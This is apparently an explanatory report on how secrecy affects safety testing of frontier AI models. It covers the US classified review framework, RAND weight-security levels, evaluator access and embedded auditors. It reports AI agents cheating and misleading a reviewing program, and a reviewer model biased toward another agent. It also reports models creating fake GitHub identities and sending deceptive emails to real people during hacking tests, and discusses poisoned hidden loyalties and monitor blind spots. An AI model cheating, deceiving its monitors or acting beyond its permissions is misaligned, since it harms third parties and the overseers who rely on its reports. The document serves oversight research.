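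The agents did all the engineering without help, but their judgement was poor. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. Each spent less than half of its budget for using the model. AI reviewers criticised their drafts over dozens of rounds and never accepted one. Many of these criticisms matched those of the human reviewers. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and continuing in the same direction.

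Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, it had nearly all the same problems, so the poor result was not limited to one system. The team plans to try newer models, which may do better.

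The two experiments are consistent if agents are good at improving a number and poor at deciding what is worth measuring. A secret project could then use agents to run its existing tests, repeat them on every checkpoint and criticise its staff's reports, but it would be unwise to let them decide whether the tests were sufficient. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how this could go wrong even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything. On safety questions where people find it hard to tell a good answer from a bad one, agents could repeat the same mistake without their human supervisors noticing, and the project would then be confident in an unsafe model.

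Agents also do not enlarge the second of Kokotajlo's small groups. Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 short papers. If thousands of agents wrote reports on the invented project's model, only the director and a few officials would still read them, probably in summaries written by another agent.

### When the tester is related to the model

Officials who restrict a secret project's model to forty people may also refuse to send its transcripts to another company's system, so the best tester available may well be the model itself or a close relative. Related models can do useful work. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early checkpoint of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the checkpoint scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training.

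The tester may have the same blind spots as the model. Suppose one AI monitor misses 10% of cheating. If a second monitor also misses 10%, and its misses are independent of the first's, the two together miss 1%. If the second monitor is a copy of the first, the two together may still miss nearly 10%.

Some evidence suggests that related models fail alike. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that an attack that worked on one model often worked on others from the same company. This doesn't directly show that related models overlook each other's faults. Attacks also carried over between different companies' models, so even an unrelated model wouldn't be fully independent.

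A tester model related to the one it is testing may also have inherited the flaw it is supposed to find. For example, if poisoned pre-training documents gave the model a hidden loyalty, a tester built from the same pre-trained model could share it. An AI reviewer can also be biased toward the agent it is reading about, as METR noticed when GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the Hugging Face transcripts.

Chen and colleagues' check for cheating has this weakness because Claude Opus 4.8 both did the cheating and confirmed the cases. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%, and in eight of them the agent had tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. The real rate could be higher if the model tends not to count its own shortcuts as cheating.

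A secret project could reduce the risk by copying another developer's open model into its secure site as an additional monitor, which would send nothing out, though the open model would probably be less capable than the project's own. Cleared staff could also check a random sample of runs. If the true rate of cheating were 2.4%, a sample of 100 runs would contain two or three cases on average and have a 91% chance of containing at least one. If twenty testers read five runs each and found ten cases, they would know that the monitor was missing most of the cheating.

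## What has happened when safety testing was done under secrecy?

The invented project's forty testers and the rules that separate them are guesswork, but governments and companies have tested real AI models under secrecy. The Manhattan Project also left a well-known account of a hazard that security rules hid from the people handling it. In most of these cases, nobody has recorded a safety problem that testers missed because of secrecy. That is weak reassurance, because the same secrecy would tend to hide such a problem.

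### The American review of frontier models

President Trump started the review on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the security agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, decides which models cross it. In the same 60 days, the agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".

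The order classifies the benchmarks and lets officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It doesn't classify the framework, but the White House declined to publish it in August, when an official said the work was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

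Only a handful of companies attended the White House briefing, and nearly everyone else is guessing at what the framework covers. Reports describe a covered model as one that is closed-source, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security. However, officials had not clearly defined the last two terms, according to a person familiar with the briefing cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, appear to fall outside the framework, and companies that make them don't know whether they could submit one.

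Secrecy makes the results less useful to the developers who do take part. METR's score for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. If the NSA tells a company only that its model crossed the threshold, the company's evaluators can't check whether the model solved the problems or cheated, or whether their own hacking tests would have predicted the result. The public has even less information. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that outsiders can't judge the quality or relevance of the benchmarks.

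There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A hacking benchmark may contain unfixed software flaws, and a published test can end up in a model's training data. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government should be able to review such models and suggests a compromise modelled on export controls. For decades, the US government has published the performance figures at which a computer chip or an encryption product needs a licence, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She proposes that officials publish an equivalent trigger for AI.

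The comparison works best for computing power, which a company can measure before training. Hacking ability is harder to measure, because a company can learn whether its model meets a public threshold only by testing it, and two tests may disagree. De Mooy's proposal would still help developers predict whether they face a review, but wouldn't let them check the government's result.

### What thirty days of access allows

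According to Nolan, officials told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, not early checkpoints. This suits a government that wants to know what the public will get, but it prevents reviewers from comparing versions.

Thirty days is enough for many short queries, but reviewers who wanted to watch a group of agents for a week at a time, to look for cooperation like that in the Hugging Face incident, could do so only about four times, one run after another. If they found something on the third run, they would have about a week left to investigate.

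The government would also hold submitted models in high-security environments and log access in detail, according to the reports, and Axios reported that employees would have limited access to the models. Nolan reads this as a restriction on the developer's own staff, who would have to reduce or stop their use of the model while the government tests it. If she is right, the restriction would close a gap, since staff can otherwise use a dangerous model freely for months before its release. But it could also keep the company's safety researchers away from the model in the last month before launch, when they would be testing the version customers will get. Neither the White House nor the companies have published a rule that would settle whether her reading is correct.

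Officials had used rougher methods before the framework existed. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that led to a worldwide suspension of its most advanced models within ninety minutes, according to *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026), a sworn statement by a lawyer at the campaign group Protect Democracy. The department later let an undisclosed list of organisations use one of the models, and it withdrew the controls on 30 June. Forlini (2026) reports that the government worked with Anthropic during this time to strengthen the models' security. Officials working out of public view therefore brought about some safety work, although outsiders can't tell how much would have happened anyway. The government also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave it early access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber.

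### What a lawsuit got out of the government

On 7 August, Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four agencies, asking for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies. By the end of the month, one agency had asked for more time, another had objected that its request came as an email attachment, and two hadn't acknowledged theirs. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. The group's account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), contends that the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release their products. The order says that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing, but the June directive to Anthropic shows that officials have other powers they can use if a company doesn't cooperate.

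*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the first records, which came quickly. They are 132 pages from the White House science office, nearly all of them blacked out. They show little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were part of the discussion.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and was withholding every page. The office withheld them despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government must by law describe what it withholds, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the resulting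 list.

| Withheld records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | national security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber information; internal deliberation and legal advice |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners may use a model early | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | national security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

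According to the list, the framework is only seven pages long, so it probably contains rules for access and not the tests themselves. The earliest messages about trusted partners date from five weeks before the framework, so the government was already deciding who could use models early while it was still writing the rules. The government chose the partners from confidential customer lists sent to the cyber director's office, so early access may depend partly on who was already buying from the companies.

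The national security exemption the government cites protects classified information, but El-Mallawany states that the White House reportedly acknowledged in August that the framework was not classified. Officials may have classified it later, or the seven pages may repeat something classified, such as the threshold. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims in the documents it reviewed.

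None of this shows what the reviewers tested, what they found, or whether any model changed as a result. CBS News reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or say whether they took part in one. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a review found nothing wrong, raised a serious warning, or never happened.

### A testing centre that stopped publishing

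The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body in the US Commerce Department, was already testing models before release and publishing reports on them. About a week after the June order, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop issuing public assessments while the agencies carried out the order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The center continued to evaluate models internally. White House officials had also told it to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

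The pause hasn't ended. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, from November, reports that the centre still isn't publishing its research and has no permanent leader. One director was hired and fired within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

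Critics told the AP that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others thought the centre's closeness to the president might bring it more prominence and money. Neither group can point to a finding that was changed or suppressed, and such a case is hard to look for now that the findings are no longer published.

The American public may be missing disclosures like the one the UK's AI Security Institute made in the summer. The institute said that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models had created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. Nolan reports that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important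 safeguards, that its researchers still don't fully understand why the models turned to real targets, and that it is adding network controls and live monitoring.

The institute's admission was embarrassing, but other laboratories could learn from it at once. If a model did the same thing during an American review, the reviewers might tell the developer, but other companies running the same kind of test would have to discover the problem themselves. Outsiders don't see even the final result of a secret review, and the result alone can hide problems. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the AP that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake it made on the way.

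### A nuclear classifier built from a list

Secrecy also hinders testing when the testers know secrets that the developer doesn't. To judge whether a chatbot's answer would help somebody build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know how to build one. In the United States that knowledge is classified, and most of an AI company's engineers can't see it.

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, worked around this. The NNSA had been testing Claude models since 2024 in a secure government system, where its experts could use their own knowledge in the questions. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the two had also built a classifier, a program that reads conversations with Claude and flags any that look like attempts to develop a weapon.

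The agency withheld its secrets and test questions but gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators that separate a worrying conversation from an ordinary one about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It kept the list's sensitivity low enough for Anthropic's technical staff to work with it. Anthropic also withheld its users' private conversations from the agency, so it had a model write several hundred artificial conversations, some harmful and some harmless, and adjusted the classifier until its labels matched the intended ones.

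Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests, catching 94.8% of the harmful examples and wrongly flagging none of the harmless ones. These figures are consistent only if most of the examples were harmful, whereas nearly all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. The false-alarm rate therefore matters most in use, but the test measured it on the smaller part of the data. If the test had included 75 harmless examples, for instance, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the true false-alarm rate at about 4%, or 40,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations.

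Anthropic reported that in real use the classifier did flag some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East when nuclear weapons were in the news, and that a second stage of review cleared them after considering the context. The classifier also flagged harmful prompts from members of Anthropic's red team, who were testing the model and didn't know the classifier was running. This was a small but useful test, because the red team hadn't written its prompts to match the list.

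The arrangement shows that an agency can turn secret knowledge into something engineers without clearance can use. It can't show how much the list leaves out. An engineer who knows that a topic is on the list, but not why, may not recognise a closely related topic that belongs there too. Only the agency's experts could spot such a gap, and they don't see the conversations the classifier lets through. The public record contains no case of a dangerous conversation getting past the classifier for this reason.

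### Commercial models on classified networks

When a company installs its model on a classified network, the people who trained it may no longer be able to see how it is used. Anthropic described this in detail after going to court in 2026 over the Pentagon's decision to label it a risk to the military supply chain. The government was worried partly that the company could interfere with Claude during operations. Anthropic's head of public-sector business replied in a sworn statement that it had no way to do so, because its staff couldn't log in to the military's systems, change the model there without approval, or see what users typed.

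That answer helped the company's case but made safety testing harder. OpenAI's researchers replayed conversations to predict how their next model would misbehave, and a developer that can't see the conversations can't do that. The military's own staff could, if they had the tools and were assigned the work.

OpenAI described a different arrangement when it announced its agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026. It said it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety software around them, and not supply versions without safety training. OpenAI engineers with security clearances would work with the government, and cleared safety and alignment researchers would be "in the loop". On paper, this is the most explicit commitment to safety staff in any of these cases.

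OpenAI hasn't said how many such researchers there are, whether they can read transcripts of classified use, or whether they can stop a deployment. A researcher who sees a model fail on a secret task may also be unable to describe the failure to the uncleared colleagues who would train the next version. Neither company has published an example of a safety problem that appeared on a classified network, or one that its staff missed there.

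### Closed projects inside companies

AI companies also keep secrets from their own employees. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its security after fears of foreign spying. Under a practice called "tenting", staff could discuss the development of o1, the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering, in shared offices only after checking that the people around them were also in the project's "tent". OpenAI also kept more of its technology on computers without an internet connection.

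These measures were meant to prevent theft, and public accounts of them contain little about safety staff. Some safety researchers must have been cleared to work on o1 before its release, since OpenAI published a safety report with the model. When they joined matters more, because a researcher who comes in a month before launch gets roughly what the government gets under the new framework, a nearly finished model and little time, and may never see the earlier versions.

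The clearest account of exclusion is about a company's board rather than its testers. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had not known in advance about the November 2022 release of ChatGPT and learned of it on Twitter. She was explaining why the board had dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, so she had a side in the dispute. Nobody has tied a particular safety failure to that episode or to tenting.

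### Green water at Oak Ridge

The effect of secrecy is best recorded in the case of the Manhattan Project, which the physicist Richard Feynman described in a 1975 talk. Workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were separating uranium that can sustain a chain reaction from uranium that can't, while scientists at Los Alamos, where Feynman worked, were designing the bomb. Few people at Oak Ridge knew what the uranium was for, and the army wanted to keep it that way.

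Oak Ridge was having trouble measuring the purity of its uranium, so Los Alamos sent the physicist Emilio Segrè to help. He saw workers wheeling around a large container of green uranium solution and asked whether they would handle it the same way once it was purified. They saw no reason to handle it differently.

Officers at the plant knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and had worked out that they would never have that much in one place. But the figure applied to dry metal. Water slows down neutrons, the particles that carry a chain reaction from one atom to the next, and slow neutrons are far better at splitting this kind of uranium. A tank of uranium solution could therefore start a chain reaction with a small fraction of the amount the officers considered dangerous. The radiation could have killed people next to the tank, though the tank would not have exploded like a bomb.

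Los Alamos had its physicists calculate safe amounts and sent Feynman to Oak Ridge. The army hesitated to let him explain the physics to the plant's staff. On the advice of Los Alamos director Robert Oppenheimer, Feynman told the officers that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff fully understood how the process worked. They gave in, and the plant's engineers redesigned the process.

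About thirty years later, Feynman told this as an entertaining story, and he may have tidied it up. But the hazard was real. In 1958, enriched uranium solution collected in a drum at Oak Ridge and started a chain reaction that exposed eight workers to radiation.

The officers had a number that was correct under conditions they didn't know about, and they applied it to their own. An evaluator in the invented project could make a similar mistake. If they received a threshold for dangerous hacking ability without learning that engineers had measured it on a single agent, they could apply it to a group of agents that is far more capable together. Segrè found the problem only because he knew about neutrons and happened to be in the plant on another errand. The invented project would have to arrange for someone with the relevant knowledge to visit its data and testing compartments.

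Oak Ridge's problem was easier in other ways. Los Alamos already understood the hazard, could calculate safe amounts, and could explain the essentials in an afternoon. With a new AI model, there may be nobody in any compartment who understands the danger, so telling everyone everything would not be enough to remove it. Even when somebody does understand it, a summary may not convey what they know, as Lamerton and Roger's auditors found with the secret loyalty.

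## Can the weights be kept safe without cutting evaluators off?

An AI evaluator often needs to run the model itself, whereas Feynman could tell Oak Ridge's engineers what they needed to know without giving them a bomb. If a copy of the weights leaks during an evaluation, the project can never get it back.

### The case for few hands

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argued for restricting access in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), drawing on interviews with about thirty experts in security and AI. By reported estimates, training GPT-4 cost OpenAI $78 million and training Gemini Ultra cost Google nearly $200 million. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense, but still needs the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand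 tokens. The owner can't monitor the stolen copy or switch it off.

Every person with access adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who can copy the weights has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of leaking them, through malice, blackmail or carelessness. By the formula for repeated queries, the chance of a leak within a year is 1% with ten such people, 3.9% with forty and 63% with a thousand. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a developer must cut the number of people with access to perhaps the low tens to secure its weights. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

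The risk also depends on how easily each person could take a copy of the weights. If an interface cut each person's chance of doing so from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, a hundred people would pose the same 1% risk that ten did before. RAND thinks interfaces of this kind can ease much of the conflict between security and productivity.

### What the security standards ask for

RAND describes five security levels, each meant to stop stronger attackers than the last. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, level 4 most operations by leading state hackers, and level 5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. A secret national project would probably want level 5, which RAND judged impossible in 2024.

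From level 3 upwards, even authorised staff must use an approved interface and may not read the weights directly. RAND's limits at level 3 allow 100 people to run any code on the weights with restricted output, 50 to work freely in an isolated room, and 20 to make copies. All 40 people in the invented project's three compartments would fit within the limit of 50, but they would compete for places with the engineers who build the model. Level 4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. Level 5 requires the stored weights to be on a completely isolated network and everyone who works with them to be supervised.

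Some of these rules would obstruct testers who never access the weights. At level 3, RAND recommends blocking queries that try to bypass a model's refusals or that ask about dangerous subjects, and it advises against any separate interface without this control. Red-teamers routinely send such queries, so the project would need to exempt them, perhaps by recording their queries without blocking them.

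RAND later extended the scheme from weights to the techniques that make training more efficient. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) define five levels of protection for these techniques in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Developers can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but techniques are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can give one away in conversation.

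Compartments are therefore their main defence. At level 2, staff follow need-to-know informally. Level 3 adds code words and written membership lists for each compartment. At level 4, encryption stops even an administrator in one compartment from reading another compartment's files, and at level 5 nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that the last rule is particularly hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas. Evaluators have the same need, so the rule would be hard on them too.

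They don't recommend a level for any particular developer but note that a developer could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2. That combination would suit safety testers, because they could talk freely with colleagues while the model remained hard to copy. A government worried about a rival state might reject it, since a rival with enough computing power could use stolen techniques to train its own model.

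### Running an analysis without holding the model

The most useful arrangement for evaluators is de facto white-box access, in which they run their analysis on the weights and take away only the results. RAND suggests two kinds of interface that could provide it.

With the first kind, security staff approve a short list of functions. In RAND's example, one function takes an input in numerical form and returns the final layer's output. Another takes gradients for the final layer and returns gradients for the input. An evaluator could use these two to search for inputs that make the model fail. Neither returns a middle layer's activations, so an evaluator who wanted to use a probe there would need security staff to approve a third function.

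Each extra function gives a thief more to work with. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that evaluators may be able to work out a model's size from its output probabilities, and perhaps recover some weights from activations and gradients. Some functions are much more dangerous than they look. A thief could copy the whole model by repeatedly calling a function that returns one chosen weight.

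RAND gives the same warning about letting users run the model with any loss function. A loss function is the formula that scores a model's output during training, and an engineer could write one whose score reveals a weight. Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning with custom loss functions in their highest level of access, so a project offering it would need a stronger barrier than a list of approved functions. Ordinary fine-tuning on chosen examples, like the training that exposed Cedar, doesn't require custom loss functions.

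RAND's second kind of interface lets evaluators run any code on a server that limits how much data can leave. They can use probes, gradients and custom fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned copies stay on the server. In one of RAND's examples, the limit is 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year, which is about 0.35% of a one-terabyte model.

Suppose a model has 10,000 activations per token at some layer, each stored in two bytes, and data can leave the server at no more than 400 kilobytes per hour. Downloading the activations for a 1,000-token transcript (20 megabytes) would take 50 hours. Downloading a finished probe at the same precision (20 kilobytes) would take three minutes. Evaluators who trained their probes on the server would hardly notice the limit, but those used to downloading activations and exploring them at their desks would have to change how they work.

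The limit needs to apply to everyone's combined total. RAND also suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps fifty researchers in all. Together they could take out 600 gigabytes a year. Compressing a one-terabyte model from sixteen bits per weight to four would shrink it to about 250 gigabytes, and it might still work well. The fifty could take out that copy in five months. They are unlikely to conspire to do so, but a hacker who controlled their accounts could do it. RAND's stricter suggestion is to release less than 1% of the weights a year in total. That would leave each researcher about 200 megabytes a year, still enough for 10,000 finished probes.

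These interfaces take time and staff. RAND notes that popular interpretability and debugging software gives its users full access to the weights, so engineers would have to rebuild it or run it behind the output limit. RAND also wants security staff to review sensitive actions beforehand. If each round of a thirty-round fine-tuning experiment needed a one-day review, the reviews alone would take six working weeks.

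Partial versions already exist for frontier models. According to Charnock and colleagues, companies have let outsiders fine-tune models on datasets the outsiders supply, view output probabilities and change how the model picks its words. But as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried white-box access on any closed model. The companies' own researchers do use white-box methods, as Anthropic's did on Claude Opus 4.6. This shows that the methods work on frontier models, but not that they would work through interfaces this strict.

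### Secure rooms and encrypted enclaves

RAND's third option is an isolated room where evaluators can run any code and see any output on computers with no outside connections. Guards make sure that nobody carries electronics in or out. Evaluators can use every method, including fine-tuning with a custom loss function, and existing interpretability software works without changes. People can still take out what they remember or write down, which is far too little to reconstruct the weights but enough to give away a training technique. Someone might also smuggle in a storage device, which RAND expects to become harder to prevent over time.

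AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes how American agencies handle highly classified material in sealed facilities with thick walls and armed guards, where staff can't even wear fitness trackers. A background check can take months or years. By some measures, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China, and many of them might not pass. Nevo told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules need to cover only small groups, because most work in AI laboratories doesn't require direct access to the full model's weights. Evaluators who need that access would fall under those rules and bear much of the inconvenience.

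Governments have used secure sites to query frontier models, as the NNSA did with Claude. METR and Redwood worked inside OpenAI's offices, but they studied transcripts and could not use the internal model. Neither case was a test of whether evaluators could do good white-box work in an isolated room.

An encrypted enclave, which RAND discusses as confidential computing, protects data while a computer is using it. The processor keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected area that the machine's administrators can't read. Before releasing the decryption key, the owner of the weights checks a signed statement from the hardware about which program is running. The owner and the evaluator can agree on that program in advance.

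An enclave can also keep the evaluator's tests secret from the model's owner. In the invented project, the testing compartment could send its unpublished hacking problems into an enclave that the training compartment had loaded with the weights. The agreed program would fine-tune the model on one solved problem, score it on the rest and return a single number. Neither compartment would see the other's secret. The test would probably expose a model like Oak.

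The program could also run probes or a gradient search, but evaluators couldn't improvise, because any change would need new approval. An enclave doesn't limit what the approved program returns, so a badly written program could still leak the weights. A flaw in the processor could also expose everything inside the enclave.

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that enclaves were the right next step for protecting weights, though they were not ready for routine use in mid-2024. Charnock and colleagues cautioned in 2026 that existing enclaves need all parties online at once and that privacy-preserving tools must become more efficient at large computations. A secret project might find it easier to get everyone online together than a company and an outside evaluator would, because all its staff work for the same director.

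### What would be worst to lose?

Interfaces, rooms and enclaves are mainly ways to protect weights. The other things evaluators need leak differently.

| Item | What a thief would gain | How it could get out | Cheap way to let evaluators use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The working model | A very large file transfer | Run analyses and return the results |
| Checkpoints | Nearly the same, if recent | The same | Add them to the existing query interface |
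| Training data | Mostly text that others can also collect, but possibly state secrets | A few copied pages, or one remembered name | Run searches and pass on flagged examples |
| Logs and transcripts | Training techniques, known weaknesses and users' secrets | A conversation or a photographed screen | Share selected transcripts |

For most projects, the weights are the most dangerous thing to lose, because a thief can use them at once. Much of the training data comes from public sources or commercial suppliers, so a rival could gather something similar. Classified data are an exception, since leaking an agent's name could get that agent killed.

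Weights can be easier to share safely than training logs, even if losing the weights would be very dangerous. An evaluator can run hundreds of tests on the weights without possessing them, but will remember what they read in a log. A project can limit the harm from sharing logs by choosing which ones to show, removing names and recording who opened each file. Charnock and colleagues also suggest letting evaluators query training data under controls instead of giving them the whole dataset.

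Some access adds almost no security risk. The hypothetical project's testers already query the finished model, so a spy would learn little more about the weights if the project added last month's checkpoint to the same interface. Hashed searches for leaked test questions reveal only whether there was a match. Logs that describe a new training method are much more sensitive, but the project could let two or three evaluators see them in a reading room.

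### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues designed three levels of model access, information and time for outside evaluators testing for dangerous abilities. Each level includes everything in the level below it. They related the levels to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries to the model, its checkpoints and a helpful-only version; full written reasoning; safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning on any examples; output probabilities; control over how the model picks words | Activations and gradients; custom loss functions; the safety filters themselves |
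| Information | Topics in the training data; standing instructions; statements about internal test results; details of safeguards | How the developer ran its own tests; settings for tools | Detailed breakdown of the data; full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Evaluators have often had less access than this. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, though elsewhere they give the period as one week. Either figure is at most a quarter of the time that even level 1 requires.

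With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, and they have little use for extra documents. Access to output probabilities can save some time, because evaluators need fewer samples for a precise estimate. But Charnock and colleagues don't think one kind of access can replace another. An evaluator who has all the documents but can only send queries may still miss a backdoor.

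The levels also help in judging access inside a secret project. The invented project's twenty testers don't reach level 1, because they can't query checkpoints or a helpful-only version. The ten people in the training compartment have level 3 access to the model but can't examine the data, and the ten in the data compartment can examine the data but don't have that access to the model. The director could truthfully say that the project's staff have everything in level 3, even though no one person has all of it.

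Some of the reasons for limiting outsiders' access don't apply to cleared employees. Charnock and colleagues worry that an evaluator who works for several companies could carry one company's secrets to another, and that companies lack staff to supervise visitors. Cleared employees work for one project, which already supervises them. Level 2 would therefore be a reasonable minimum for the invented project's testers, with level 3 for some of them through a restricted interface or a secure room.

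The time limit needs more adjustment. A company's evaluators work towards a release date, but a secret project may never release its model, and its engineers may start using it the day training ends. The 20 business days should therefore come before internal use. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change a lot during such a window. Testers with access to checkpoints could prepare their tests during training and spend the window on the final version.

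### Outsiders with an employee's access

Even an evaluator with level 3 access depends on the project's managers for a job. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed the idea. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

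Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the labs they assess.

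The companies' main security concern was that evaluators might take secrets to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that as recently as 5 October both companies had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Anthropic said the description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

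On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started working in its offices. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, they have company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk evaluators. They can't see customer data, legally protected exchanges with lawyers or, by default, the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly if it thinks they are excessive. The six can't share their work even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

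These terms are much better than a week of queries, but withholding the architecture could matter. For example, the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra affects how far a monitor can trust the model's written reasoning. Clubic reports that Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, after an internal review, but the evaluators may not know which details to ask for.

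Six people also can't read everything an AI company produces. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The Hugging Face investigation supports his prediction, since its three investigators had 1,300 transcripts to review and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents.

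OpenAI was still "actively finalizing contracts" with assessors in October, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni also said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an embedded evaluator learns much less if employees are unsure what they may say.

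A secret project could copy most of Anthropic's arrangement by clearing a few outsiders and letting them work on site. But it could not give them the right to publish, so they would need to report to somebody with the power to act on what they found.

### A board that can stop the project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a civilian board of technical experts that Congress would empower to approve or block the training and internal use of large models. Its members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as the contractors who work on site. That might be very little in a compartmented project, where a contractor sees only one compartment, so the board would need access to all of them.

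She would also let any member of the technical staff halt a training run at once, though longer halts would need more senior approval. They would need to go through only one designated person, who would avoid contact with the model so as not to be manipulated by it. She acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse this power and offers a weaker version, in which staff request a halt and the audit or risk team answers quickly. Neither version would help the invented project's testers much, because they can't see the training runs.

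For slower disagreements, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a panel of three, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command. A representative would speak for the objector, who could stay anonymous. Staying anonymous would be hard in the invented project, where only ten people could have written an objection that mentioned a training log.

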